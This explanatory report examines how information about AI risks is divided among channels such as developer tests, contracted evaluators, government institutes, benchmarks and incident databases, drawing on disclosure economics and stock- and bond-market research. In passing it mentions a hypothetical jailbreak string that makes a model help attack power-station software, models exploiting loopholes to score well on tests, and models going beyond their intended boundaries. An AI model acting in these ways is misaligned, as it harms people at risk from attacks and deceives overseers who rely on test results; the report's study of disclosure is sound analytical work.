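# How splitting AI testing and incident disclosure across channels affects what is known about AI risks

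## The channels that carry information about AI risks

Companies that build AI systems test them before and after release, and also hire outside organisations to test them. Government institutes run their own tests, researchers and ordinary users come across weaknesses, and journalists and courts record harm. Each of these channels has its own rules on who may see a finding and who may publish it. Those rules affect how much governments, companies and the public learn about AI risks, and how soon.

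Suppose a string of nonsense text, pasted in front of a request, makes an AI model stop refusing to help with attacks on power-station software. Suppose the same string also works on four other companies' models.

If the developer's own staff find the string, they can repair their model without telling anyone outside the company. An evaluator working under contract would tell the developer that hired it, and would normally need that developer's consent before warning the other four. A government institute would tell the developer and probably its own country's security services, then decide how much to tell the public. An outside researcher has no obvious place to report it. Longpre (2025) observed in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* that people who find flaws in AI systems tend to tell nobody, email one company, or post the flaw on social media to be the first to publish it. A post could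 reach all five companies and attackers on the same day. The finder may also be a victim, such as an electricity firm whose turbines have stopped. Its engineers would see the damage but might never learn that an AI model contributed to it, and the other four companies would probably hear of the case only if it reached the press or a court.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, and frontier developers are the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. For one evaluation, published in December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company. AISI put each model on a computer connected to the network, with the single goal of taking administrative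 control of the Windows systems in the research domain. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

A language model only produces text, so to act on a network it needs a harness, which is the software, tools and settings through which testers run it. The harness passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output and can cap the time and money spent. AISI noted that better harness software or a bigger budget could have improved the model's results. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, thinks the prompts in a harness may also affect how often a model cheats in a test.

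Safeguards are the measures that keep a model from doing harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering what users send. AISI had switched them off for Zero Energy. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the model on sale has stricter protections. A test result for a model may therefore not hold for the product that customers use. Developers give some of the detail readers need to judge this in a system card, which reports a model's tests and safeguards at release.

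A flaw is a weakness in an AI system that could lead to harm, whether or not it has done so. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit set for it, and a near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. The model's vulnerability to the nonsense string is a flaw from the day the model exists. It leads to an incident if an attacker uses the string to black out a town, or to a near miss if the attack fails because an engineer unplugs the right machine by chance. Laws and databases define these terms differently.

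### Who tests, and who reads the results

A channel is any route by which information about an AI system's risks passes from those who find it to others. A channel is public if anyone can read what it carries and restricted if only named parties can. Several of the channels below are partly public and partly restricted.

| Channel | Who puts information in | Who can read it | When | Who decides on publication |
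|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own tests | The developer's staff | The developer; everyone, for what goes into the system card | During training, at release and after | The developer |
| Contracted evaluators | Outside organisations with special access | The developer; everyone, for published reports | Mostly before release | The evaluator, subject to the developer's approval |
| Government institutes | The institute's staff | The developer and parts of government; everyone, for selected results | Before and after release | The institute or the government above it |
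| Public benchmarks | Whoever runs the test | Everyone, for scores; often nobody outside, for the questions | Mostly after release | Whoever runs the test |
| Bug bounties | Researchers and users | The company that receives the report | Mostly after release | Usually the company |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six member companies | The same six companies | Continuously | The Forum and its members |
| Legal filings: securities reports | Companies that securities law covers | Everyone | Every quarter and year, and after major events | The law sets the duty; the company writes the text |
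| Legal filings: incident reports | Companies under a reporting duty | The receiving authority | Within a set time after an event | The authority, within the law |
| Public incident databases | Editors and contributors, from public sources | Everyone | After the news is out | The editors |
| Company posts | The company | Everyone | When the company chooses | The company |

Much of the testing takes place inside the companies, as Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Staff combine automated sets of questions with red-teaming, or trying to get past a model's safeguards through role-play, misleading instructions and repeated questioning. They have the deepest access to the models and can correct weaknesses during training. Most public data on model safety also comes from developers' own tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent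 Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

Contracted evaluators see some of what a developer's staff see. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving testers early versions of models and versions with fewer safeguards, and giving some of them access to the model's written reasoning. In exchange, the testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and the contract excerpts that OpenAI printed require its written approval before testers publish. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, regardless of the results. Before writing its public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each participating developer, and the developers then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose.

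The UK institute has no legal power to make companies share models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), so it relies on voluntary agreements with the main developers for access. When it was called the AI Safety Institute, it said that it keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests, and that it aims to publish "a select portion" of its results. People outside the institute also see results that it does not publish. It shares findings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, and the prime minister received the Zero Energy results before the public did.

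Its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department and spends $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026). The White House has also kept its own voluntary testing framework from the public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

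A benchmark is a standardised test, so testers can use it to compare many models. One example is DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI. It contains 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and Scale has tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. Scale withholds the data because models learn widely distributed tests, which makes their scores misleading, as its policy head explained in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan opened a public tracker covering 17 models. On its test of whether a model exploits loopholes to score well, GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

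### How flaws and incidents come out

Bug bounties pay outsiders to report weaknesses. They are an established practice for ordinary software. Google alone paid out $12 million in a year, according to Longpre, and researchers who follow the rules have some protection from lawsuits. When he spoke in April 2025, there was neither legal protection nor payment for reporting most other kinds of AI flaw, though OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to offer bounties.

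Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, agreed in March 2025 to tell one another about certain risks. The agreement covers flaws such as ways to bypass safeguards, threats from people trying to gain access to or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies but gives no examples or counts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had already described the details of implementation and use as unclear.

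Legal filings are either securities disclosures or incident reports. American securities law requires companies to publish material risks in annual and quarterly reports and after major events. Tech Policy Press' *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* presents this system as a model for AI. Because the disclosures are written for investors, they may omit a danger to the public that would not affect the share price. Under AI incident laws, reports go to an authority, and the public may see none of their contents.

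The editors of public incident databases collect cases from public sources, as Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) described in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, so the databases omit cases that nobody has made public. The best-known one, the AI Incident Database, held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) examined it in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. They found that it and similar projects recorded tangible harm but left out vulnerabilities and near misses.

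Companies also post news on their websites. OpenAI (2026) posted in August that models had gone beyond their intended boundaries in two outside tests. Posts can be quick and detailed, but each company describes only its own part of what happened. Disclosures by several customers of one testing firm turned out to stem from a single faulty test scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

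### Sharing and reporting

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, though people often treat them as the same. Information sharing is a continuing two-way exchange that depends on trust and usually happens before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to an authority after an event that meets a set definition, and the law generally requires it.

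The distinction matters most for near misses. The Forum argues that voluntary sharing generally suits them better, since a broad duty to report would make serious cases harder to find among trivial ones, and companies would share less if sharing triggered a legal obligation. Both effects are plausible, but the brief provides no measurements of either, and the Forum's members are among the companies that such a duty would bind. A near miss shared only through the Forum also stays among six companies. Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers disclose near misses to government and independent experts as well as to each other.

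### What fragmentation means

Fragmentation is the division of information about the same systems among several channels with different rules on access and publication. People who complain about it may mean that there are too many channels, or that the rules on transparency are unequal. Either can change without the other. When CAISSI stopped publishing, the number of channels stayed the same but the public knew less. In November 2026 OpenAI added channels by giving four outside organisations access to its internal models, but each on different terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, while Goodfire has undefined "deep access".

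Unequal access rules matter more than the number of channels. If ten channels are all public, anyone can collect what is in them, though this takes work and differences between the tests can cause some confusion. If one of the ten is restricted, outsiders cannot collect everything and may not even know that something is missing. Whoever controls that channel can also disclose selectively, publishing favourable results and withholding others.

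Restricting information can still be useful. Publishing the nonsense string before the five companies had fixed their models would have helped attackers. METR, which is bound by such restrictions, considers it valuable that developers can show technical details to outsiders without making them public. Without confidentiality, developers would probably never share some of this information.

### Four measures of information quality

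Coverage is the share of relevant findings and events that reaches a given reader. For example, a member of the Forum has better coverage of ways around safeguards than a journalist does. Timeliness is the delay between a discovery and the reader learning of it. AISI published its Zero Energy results two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on the market.

Two results are comparable when a difference between them can be attributed to the systems rather than the tests. Comparability is easily lost, even within one evaluation. TRT Haber reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 5 hours and 18 minutes, while Help Net Security reported median times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The shorter time presumably comes from a single fast run. Comparing it with the older model's median makes the new model look eight times as fast, but the ratio between the two medians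 is less than three.

Verifiability is how far someone other than the source can check a claim. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, secretly tested whether four commercial AI models would help plan a terrorist attack. Its public report leaves out the prompts and the "recipes" for safety reasons and does not disclose which model received which scenario, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Readers therefore cannot check the alarming findings against any one product. The measures can also conflict. For example, withholding DualChem's questions keeps its scores meaningful but makes them harder for outsiders to check.

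### Terms from finance

Financial markets divide information in a similar way. Exchanges display orders to buy and sell before executing them, while trading venues called dark pools do not. A pension fund with a million shares to sell may prefer a dark pool, because traders who saw such a large order would lower their bids.

Price discovery is the process by which trading brings private information into a public price. For example, when someone who knows that a company is in trouble sells its shares, the selling pushes the public price down. A consolidated tape is a single public record that combines trade or price data from all venues, so investors don't have to check each one.

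## What theory predicts when information is divided

Economists have studied two problems that resemble the splitting up of AI safety information. Disclosure theory is about what a company will publish when it knows something its customers would like to know. Market theory is about how much of traders' private knowledge ends up in prices when trading is split across several places. These economists did not have AI in mind, so some of their assumptions may not hold for safety tests.

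### Why companies might publish everything

Suppose five developers have each tested one AI model for safety, and the scores out of 100 are 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Customers know these five scores but not which developer has which, and they pay more for a model they believe to be safer. If nobody publishes, customers value every model as if it had scored the average, 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. The three unpublished scores then average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. The last two average 20, so the developer with 30 also publishes. Customers then know that the remaining model scored 10.

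*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns a commission on the quantity he sells. He may conceal data or be vague, but he can't lie, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything. Economists call this process unravelling. Sanford Grossman reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

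If this held for AI, fragmentation would do little harm, because companies would volunteer whatever their restricted channels contained. But the result can fail when publishing also hurts the developer. Suppose each developer loses the equivalent of 15 points by publishing, because rivals or attackers learn from the report. The developers with 90, 70 and 50 still publish. The developer with 30 would gain only 10 points by separating itself from the model that scored 10, so it stays silent, and customers can't tell a mediocre model from a dangerous one. Robert Verrecchia analysed losses of this kind in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). AI developers face them too, as the nonsense string illustrates.

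### When nobody knows whether a test took place

Unravelling also requires customers to know that the company has something to disclose. Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). In his theory, a manager who wants a high share price may or may not have information. He can publish any information he has, but he can't prove that he has none. Investors therefore can't assume that every silent manager is hiding something, so managers with bad news can pass for managers with no news.

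Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed the argument in *Disclosure When the Market Is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). In their model, managers publish results above some threshold and withhold those below it. The more confident investors are that a manager has information, the lower the threshold and the more bad news managers disclose. Unravelling, where managers disclose everything, is the extreme case in which investors are certain that the manager has information.

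Suppose 50 of 100 AI models are unsafe. Developers test 60 of them, chosen without regard to safety, using a test that makes no errors. They find 30 safe models and 30 unsafe ones, and publish only the 30 good results. The public sees no results for the other 70 models, of which 30 failed the test and 40 were never tested. Half of the untested models are also unsafe. So 50 of the 70 models without published results are unsafe, or 71%, compared with 50% of all the models.

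In an example with 100 models, half are unsafe, and developers disclose a test result only when it shows a model is safe. If everyone knows that developers test every model, they can infer that the 50 silent models are all unsafe. If developers test none, a silent model has a 50% chance of being unsafe. In general, if a share *u* of models is unsafe and developers test a share *t*, the chance that a silent model is unsafe is *u* / (1 − *t*(1 − *u*)). In this example, testing 90% of the models raises that chance to 91%.

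Now suppose that someone publishes a list of the 60 models that developers have tested, without any results. Readers can cross off the 30 with published good results and conclude that the other 30 are unsafe. For the 40 models missing from the list, the estimated chance of being unsafe drops from 71% to 50%. The main argument for registers of tests is that readers can learn from knowing a test took place, even if its result stays secret.

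The inference works only if the developer would have published a good result. If a government institute never publishes its results, readers stay at 50% for every model it has tested. Selective publication is therefore more informative than blanket secrecy, provided readers know about the test and which results the institute tends to publish.

A public list of tests could also discourage testing. Suppose customers buy any model that they think has at most a 60% chance of being unsafe. Without the list, they put that chance at 71% for a model with no disclosed result and don't buy it, so developers have a reason to test because they need a good result to sell. With the list, customers can see that a model is untested, put the chance at 50%, and buy it. Its developer would gain nothing from a good result and would lose sales after a bad one. The list therefore seems to work best where testing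 is compulsory or where customers refuse untested models.

### Choosing among several tests

The theoretical models discussed so far include at most one test. In practice, a developer may have results from its own staff, a contractor and several benchmarks, and can choose which to publicise.

Suppose a model's true score is 60, and five independent tests each measure it with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. About two thirds of results will fall between 50 and 70, but the highest of the five will be 71.6 on average. Publishing only that result overstates the true score by an average of 11.6 points, even though nobody has falsified anything. With ten tests, the average overstatement would be 15.4 points.

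| What readers get | Average overstatement | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| One test, chosen in advance | 0 | 10 |
| The best of five, presented as a single test | 11.6 | 13.4 |
| The best of five, with the number of tests stated | 0, after readers subtract 11.6 | 6.7 |
| The average of all five | 0 | 4.5 |

If a developer runs five tests and publishes only the best result without mentioning the others, readers are thus worse informed than if it had run just one. Stating that there were five tests, even without publishing the other results, halves the error. Selection also distorts comparisons between developers. If a rival with an equally safe model runs one test and publishes it whatever the result, it will appear to be 11.6 points behind.

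These figures assume that the tests are independent. Tests that share questions or a harness will also share errors, which reduces both the inflation from cherry-picking and the accuracy gained by averaging all the results. If half of the error variance is common to all five tests, choosing the best result overstates the score by 8.2 points instead of 11.6, but the average of all five has an error of 7.7 points instead of 4.5.

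A duty to publish every result wouldn't remove the problem if the company still chose how to test. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a prosecutor who must by law report an investigation in full. The judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions per 100 defendants. Suppose the prosecutor instead orders an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Even though the judge knows how the investigation works, she convicts all 60 incriminated defendants, because each is as likely to be guilty as innocent and that is just enough for her to convict.

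An AI developer could choose a test that every safe model passes and many unsafe ones pass too. Readers who see all the results and understand the test would not be misled about the odds that a model is safe, but they would learn less than they could from a harder test. To judge published results, readers need to know who chose the test as well as how many tests were run.

### Why separate venues may stay separate

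In disclosure theory, one party decides what to reveal. In a financial market, many traders reveal information through their actions, and the rules of each venue affect where they trade.

Separate trading venues may not merge by themselves, even though buyers want to be where the sellers are. In *Consolidation, Fragmentation, and the Disclosure of Trading Information*, Madhavan (1995) found two groups with reasons to resist merging. Large traders who trade several times can benefit when venues don't disclose their trades, since each disclosed sale would lower the price of the next. Dealers, who buy from and sell to investors on their own account, can benefit from separate venues because they face less price competition than in a unified market.

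A fragmented market may therefore stay fragmented unless disclosure is mandatory. Madhavan found that fragmentation makes prices more volatile and less efficient, so some of the harm falls on people who had no say in the arrangement.

The argument applies fairly easily to AI because it requires only that those who control the channels gain from confidentiality. Developers may gain from keeping test details from rivals and critics, and evaluators may gain access by promising discretion. If so, voluntary channels could remain separate for a long time even if the public would be better off with a common one. But without confidentiality, the information might not be shared at all. The theory doesn't capture this possibility because it assumes that trades happen with or without confidentiality.

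### How a dark pool can improve the public price

*Do Dark Pools Harm Price Discovery?* (Zhu, 2014) showed that dark pools can improve price discovery, even though they hide orders.

In his theory, a share will turn out to have either a high or a low value, and informed traders have paid to find out which. Liquidity traders buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as a need for cash. Both kinds of trader choose between an exchange and a dark pool. On the exchange, a market maker fills every order but charges for it by selling slightly above the middle price and buying slightly below it. The dark pool matches buyers with sellers at the middle price, which is cheaper, but it can fill an order only if somebody wants the opposite trade.

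Informed traders have the same information, so they all want to buy if the news is good and sell if it is bad. A dark pool with 100 buy orders and 60 sell orders cannot fill 40 of the buy orders, and the informed traders are on the crowded side. They also lose their advantage if they are still waiting when the news breaks. Liquidity traders are less likely to be on the crowded side, so the dark pool suits them better. Zhu told MIT News that the dark pool works like "a screening device". It draws more liquidity traders than informed traders away from the exchange, so the remaining orders there more clearly reflect what informed traders know.

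In one of Zhu's numerical examples, where the private information is very valuable, adding a dark pool cuts the exchange's pricing error from 7.1% to 2.6%. But trading on the exchange generally becomes more expensive, because a larger share of the people trading with the market maker know more than he does. In rare cases, the price also ends up further from the truth than it would have without the dark pool, because heavy selling unrelated to the information outweighs informed buying, or the reverse. The benefit also shrinks the longer the information stays private.

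The result depends on liquidity traders being free to move between venues. In an earlier theory by Mao Ye (2011), only the informed trader could choose a venue, and the dark pool harmed price discovery. Zhu also built an example in which some liquidity traders must use the exchange and others must use the dark pool. Adding the dark pool then draws only informed traders away from the exchange, and the public price becomes less informative.

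AI testing looks closer to this unfavourable case. The outsiders with the best access to unreleased models are contracted evaluators, whose agreements tie them to a restricted channel. Independent researchers are freer to publish but usually know less about the models. AI testing also has no obvious equivalent of the crowded dark pool, because ten people who privately report the same flaw to a developer don't prevent one another from being heard. Zhu's theory therefore gives little reason to expect that restricted AI channels improve the public ones, though it shows that secrecy in one place need not reduce what the public learns elsewhere.

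Zhu also shows that if the dark pool reports only its total volume, the public can almost always work out what the informed traders know. Suppose there are 20 informed traders, all on the exchange, while liquidity traders split evenly between the two venues. The exchange reports 70 buy orders and 60 sell orders. If the informed traders are buying, liquidity traders placed 50 buy orders and 60 sell orders in each venue, so the dark pool could match 50 pairs. If the informed traders are selling, liquidity traders placed 70 buy orders and 40 sell orders in each venue, so the dark pool could match only 40. A reported volume of 50 therefore means that the informed traders are buying and the share is worth more.

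This is much like the list of tests without results. In both cases, publishing how much happened in a restricted channel leaves outsiders better informed, while the contents stay private. The inference is exact in Zhu's market because traders know how the two venues relate. Someone who learned that frontier developers had exchanged 40 warnings in a year could infer far less, although a jump from 40 to 400 would presumably be worth asking about.

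### When each price contains less but all prices contain more

Dark pools take their prices from exchanges, but when a share trades on several exchanges, each sets its own price. Chen and Duffie (2021), in *Market Fragmentation*, found that each of these prices contains less information than the price in a single market, but all of them together contain more.

In the working-paper version, large traders start with different amounts of an asset, and each knows only its own amount. They want to even out their holdings, but big orders move the price against them, so they trade less than they would like. With several exchanges, they can split their orders, and an order on one exchange doesn't directly worsen the price they get on another. They therefore trade more in total, and their trades reveal more about their holdings. Each exchange also has its own random orders from liquidity traders,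 which add noise to its price, but anyone who can see all the prices can average out much of that noise.

The formulas that Chen and Duffie derived can be turned into numbers. Take four large traders, and let the total variance of the random orders be three times the variance of one trader's holding. In a single market, the price accounts for 37% of the variance in the traders' average holding. With five exchanges, the figures depend on how many prices an observer can see:

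| Prices seen | Share of the variance accounted for |
|---|---|
| The only price in a single market | 37% |
| One of five | 21% |
| Two of five | 35% |
| Three of five | 44% |
| All five | 57% |

The split benefits only observers who see enough of the prices. In this example, an observer needs three of the five to be better informed than before. Someone who sees only one exchange's price loses almost half of the information the single price contained. If safety information behaves similarly, an extra channel could help a government institute that receives reports from every channel but leave a journalist who reads only system cards knowing less.

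Splitting the market adds information only because the large traders reveal more of what they know. If they had not changed their behaviour, the five prices together would have contained exactly as much information as the single price did. By the same logic, dividing a fixed amount of AI testing among ten organisations creates no new knowledge. Extra channels add knowledge only if they bring out tests or reports that would not otherwise exist, such as a report from an employee who would speak to a regulator but not to a manager.

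Prices in Chen and Duffie's model reveal how much of the asset the traders hold, not what it will pay out. This limits the comparison, because people who want to know about AI risks care about the equivalent of the payout. Lou and Rahi (2026), in *Market Fragmentation*, studied a market in which some traders know the payout. They also distinguished liquidity traders who can use every exchange from those who can use only one.

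In Lou and Rahi's theory, each price is as informative as the price in a single market would be, however many exchanges there are. Adding exchanges makes the prices together more informative, up to a point. Noise from traders who use only one exchange differs from price to price, so it averages out, but noise from traders who are active on every exchange affects all prices alike, so it doesn't. Past that point, this shared noise grows fast enough to outweigh the benefit of another price. The limit is about 6 exchanges in one example and about 10 in another, where there are more traders or a smaller gap between what they know. Each added exchange leaves traders who can use only one worse off.

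The same problem arises when AI tests share errors. An eleventh benchmark with the same flaws as the first ten would add little information.

### Predictions that evidence can test

Applied to AI, these theories lead to the following predictions.

- **Selective disclosure should be most common where outsiders can't tell which tests took place.** Someone could check this by comparing what companies publish with a complete set of results for the same models. If good and bad results turned out to be equally likely to appear, the arguments of Dye and of Jung and Kwon would not apply.
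- **More bad results should come out once people know that a test took place.** The best evidence would come from before and after a rule that made tests visible but left publication voluntary. The number of tests also needs watching, since companies might respond by testing less.
- **Scores that developers choose to publish should be higher than scores that someone had committed to publishing in advance.** The gap should grow with the number of tests the developer could choose from. A fair comparison has to use the same model and a similar harness, or differences between the tests will look like selection.
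- **Voluntary channels should remain separate where the parties that control them gain from confidentiality.** Madhavan's argument would look weak for AI if competing developers pooled their full test results in public without any legal duty to do so.
- **A restricted channel should improve public information only if well-informed people keep using the public one.** If the best-informed testers move to confidential work and public reports become less detailed, that would match the case in which Zhu's result reverses.
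- **Additional channels should widen the gap between readers with broad access and readers with narrow access.** Broad access would have to bring earlier warnings or more accurate estimates, and not merely more documents.
- **Combining channels should help less when their tests share errors.** Adding a test with a new method should then improve predictions of real incidents by more than adding another version of an old one.

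## Evidence from stock and bond markets

Researchers can check theories about divided markets against trading data, because trading venues record the price, size and time of each trade. Many studies measure the cost of trading by the spread, which is the gap between the price an investor pays to buy a share and the lower price the investor would get for selling it. If a share costs $10.02 to buy and sells for $9.98, the spread is four cents. Other studies measure price efficiency, which is how quickly prices reflect new information. When prices are efficient, past price movements don't help predict the next one, so a predictable pattern suggests that information is arriving late. Efficiency is closer to what people want from AI testing, but a change that improves one measure can worsen the other.

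### When share trading spreads across venues

The number of US trading venues nearly tripled between 2004 and 2013. O'Hara and Ye (2011), in *Is market fragmentation harming market quality?*, compared US stocks by how widely their trading was spread across venues. The more fragmented stocks cost less to trade, their orders were filled faster and their prices were more efficient, although the prices were also more volatile over short periods. By contrast, Chung and Chuwonganant (2012) found wider spreads and slower trading after Regulation NMS, a set of rules that made US exchanges compete harder from 2007.

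Haslag and Ringgenberg (2017), in *The demise of the NYSE and NASDAQ*, traced much of the disagreement to company size. In daily data from 1996 to 2014, a one-standard-deviation increase in fragmentation went with spreads that were 2.2% narrower on average. For the smallest companies, the same increase went with spreads that were 22.7% wider and prices that were 2.8% less efficient. The pattern held when they used the start of Regulation NMS, and later the number of venues in the country, to separate the effect of fragmentation from other changes. The likely reason is that small companies' shares have so few buyers that some may never meet a seller when trading is spread over many venues, while large companies' shares still have many buyers at each venue.

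Results also depend on which venues an investor can use. In *The Impact of Dark Trading and Visible Fragmentation on Market Quality*, Degryse, de Jong and van Kervel (2015) separated the effects of competition between exchanges from those of dark trading in Dutch stocks. Competition between exchanges made trading easier for investors who could use all of them, but harder for those who sent orders only to the traditional exchange. This matches Chen and Duffie's prediction that a split helps people with a broad view and hurts people with a narrow one. Dark trading made it harder to trade overall.

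Even visible competition has mixed effects. After Switzerland lost its "equivalent" status under EU market rules, the share of Swiss stock trading on rival venues fell from about 30% to zero. According to Markets Media's *Plato publishes research on exchange fragmentation market quality*, spreads then widened by 23% for stocks where traders had competed hardest to offer good prices, but by only 5% for other Swiss stocks, about as much as for a comparison group in Germany. By contrast, *Trading in Fragmented Markets* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2021) estimates that one Australian security's spread would be 23% lower on one exchange than on two. With two exchanges, fast traders can respond to news on one by trading at outdated prices on the other, and the people offering those prices charge more to cover the loss. The Swiss result is stronger evidence because the Australian figure is a model's prediction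 for a single security.

### How much hidden trading does harm

The most detailed study of hidden trading, *Dark trading and price discovery* (Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, 2015), covers Australia's 500 largest listed companies from February 2008 to October 2011. Australia had only one stock exchange at the time, so competition between exchanges did not complicate the analysis.

Brokers could avoid displaying an order in two ways. They could negotiate a block trade at any price, if it was worth at least A$1 million or was part of a portfolio worth A$5 million. They could also make a dark trade of any size, at a price no worse than the best displayed prices. Both kinds of trade had to appear on the exchange's record immediately. Together they made up about 18% of trading by value. Over the period, the number of dark pools run by brokers grew from 4 to 16, and the average dark trade shrank from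 about A$150,000 to A$10,000.

For each company on each day, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš measured how well past price movements predicted later ones. Dark trading did not harm price efficiency, and may have improved it, while it stayed below about 10% of the money traded in a company's shares. Above that level, prices were less efficient than they would have been with no dark trading. An increase in dark trading's share from 10% to 20% worsened the measures by 10% to 15% of a standard deviation.

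However, traders might choose dark pools because prices are already poor, which would make dark trading look more harmful than it is. The researchers therefore looked at changes in dark trading that had other causes. For instance, dark trading became easier in November 2009, when brokers no longer had to display an order for ten seconds before trading it in the dark. With this method, the estimated harm rose to between 19% and 26% of a standard deviation, which is noticeable but not dramatic.

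Block trades did no such harm, and they may have improved prices when they made up no more than about 40% of the money traded. To arrange one, a broker calls large investors who might buy but have not placed an order. Many of these trades would not otherwise have happened, whereas most dark trades would have taken place on the exchange. A private venue therefore seems more useful when it adds new activity than when it takes activity away from a public one.

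The Australian results support only part of Zhu's theory. Dark trades carried less information than trades on the exchange, as he predicted, but large amounts of dark trading made prices less informative. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš point out that in Zhu's theory, all informed traders know the same thing. If each trader has to pay for a different piece of information, research becomes less profitable when uninformed traders move to dark trading, and traders may do less of it. AI testers are more like traders with different information, since a chemist and a hacker will find different problems in the same AI model.

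In May 2013 Australia began to require that dark trades below block size give investors a better price than the displayed one. ASIC (2014), the country's market regulator, said that spreads had widened for stocks with many such trades. It also objected that hidden orders could jump ahead of displayed orders at the same price, which left traders little reason to display theirs. Dark trading continued after the rule and, excluding blocks, reached 18.3% of turnover in the ASX200, an index of large companies, in June 2025, according to Liquidnet's *Australia Dark Report* (2025). This is well above the 10% threshold, but that threshold comes from data collected before the rule and may no longer apply.

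### Why the studies disagree less than they seem to

Most studies that found benefits looked at displayed orders, large companies or investors who could trade everywhere. Harm appeared mainly with small companies, investors tied to one exchange, or a lot of hidden ("dark") trading. Volatility is an exception, since Körber, Linton and Vogt found in *The Effect of Fragmentation in Trading on Market Quality in the UK* that visible fragmentation and dark trading both reduced volatility, although dark trading also made it less steady.

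US venues are also closely linked. Their trades go onto a shared public record, and since 2007 a venue generally may not fill an order at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere. O'Hara and Ye concluded that their results fit "a single virtual market with multiple points of entry". Studies of venues linked this way are therefore weak evidence about AI testers who never see one another's results.

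These studies cannot easily isolate the effect of a public record of trades, because US and Australian investors had one throughout. Even Australia's dark pools hid only orders, and everyone could see completed trades. A confidential AI test whose result is never released hides more than a dark pool does. The closest evidence on the effect of a public record comes from a market that had previously lacked one.

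### When US bond prices became public

Investors usually buy and sell corporate bonds through dealers, and before July 2002 they had no public record of most prices. Suppose an insurance company wanted to sell a bond and a dealer offered $98. The dealer might have sold the same bond that morning for $99.50, but the insurer couldn't know this and could only check the offer by calling other dealers.

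From July 2002, bond dealers had to report their trades to TRACE, a system run by the securities industry's own regulator. They had 75 minutes to report each trade at first, and 15 minutes from July 2005. The regulator first published prices mainly for the largest and safest bonds and added others in stages, so researchers could compare bonds with public prices to bonds without them.

Three studies made such comparisons: *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds* (Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman, 2006); *Corporate Bond Market Transaction Costs and Transparency* (Edwards, Harris and Piwowar, 2007); and *Transparency and Liquidity* (Goldstein, Hotchkiss and Sirri, 2007).

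| Study | Trades | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessembinder and colleagues | Trades by large institutions around July 2002 | Before and after TRACE began | Trading costs fell by about 50% for bonds in TRACE and by about 20% for other bonds |
| Edwards and colleagues | A complete record of US trades, January 2003 to January 2005 | Bonds with and without public prices, and the same bonds before and after publication | Costs were lower with public prices, and fell when publication began |
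| Goldstein and colleagues | Medium-grade (BBB) bonds, from April 2003 | 120 bonds whose prices became public, and similar bonds whose prices did not | Costs fell except for very large trades and for bonds that rarely traded; trading volume did not rise |

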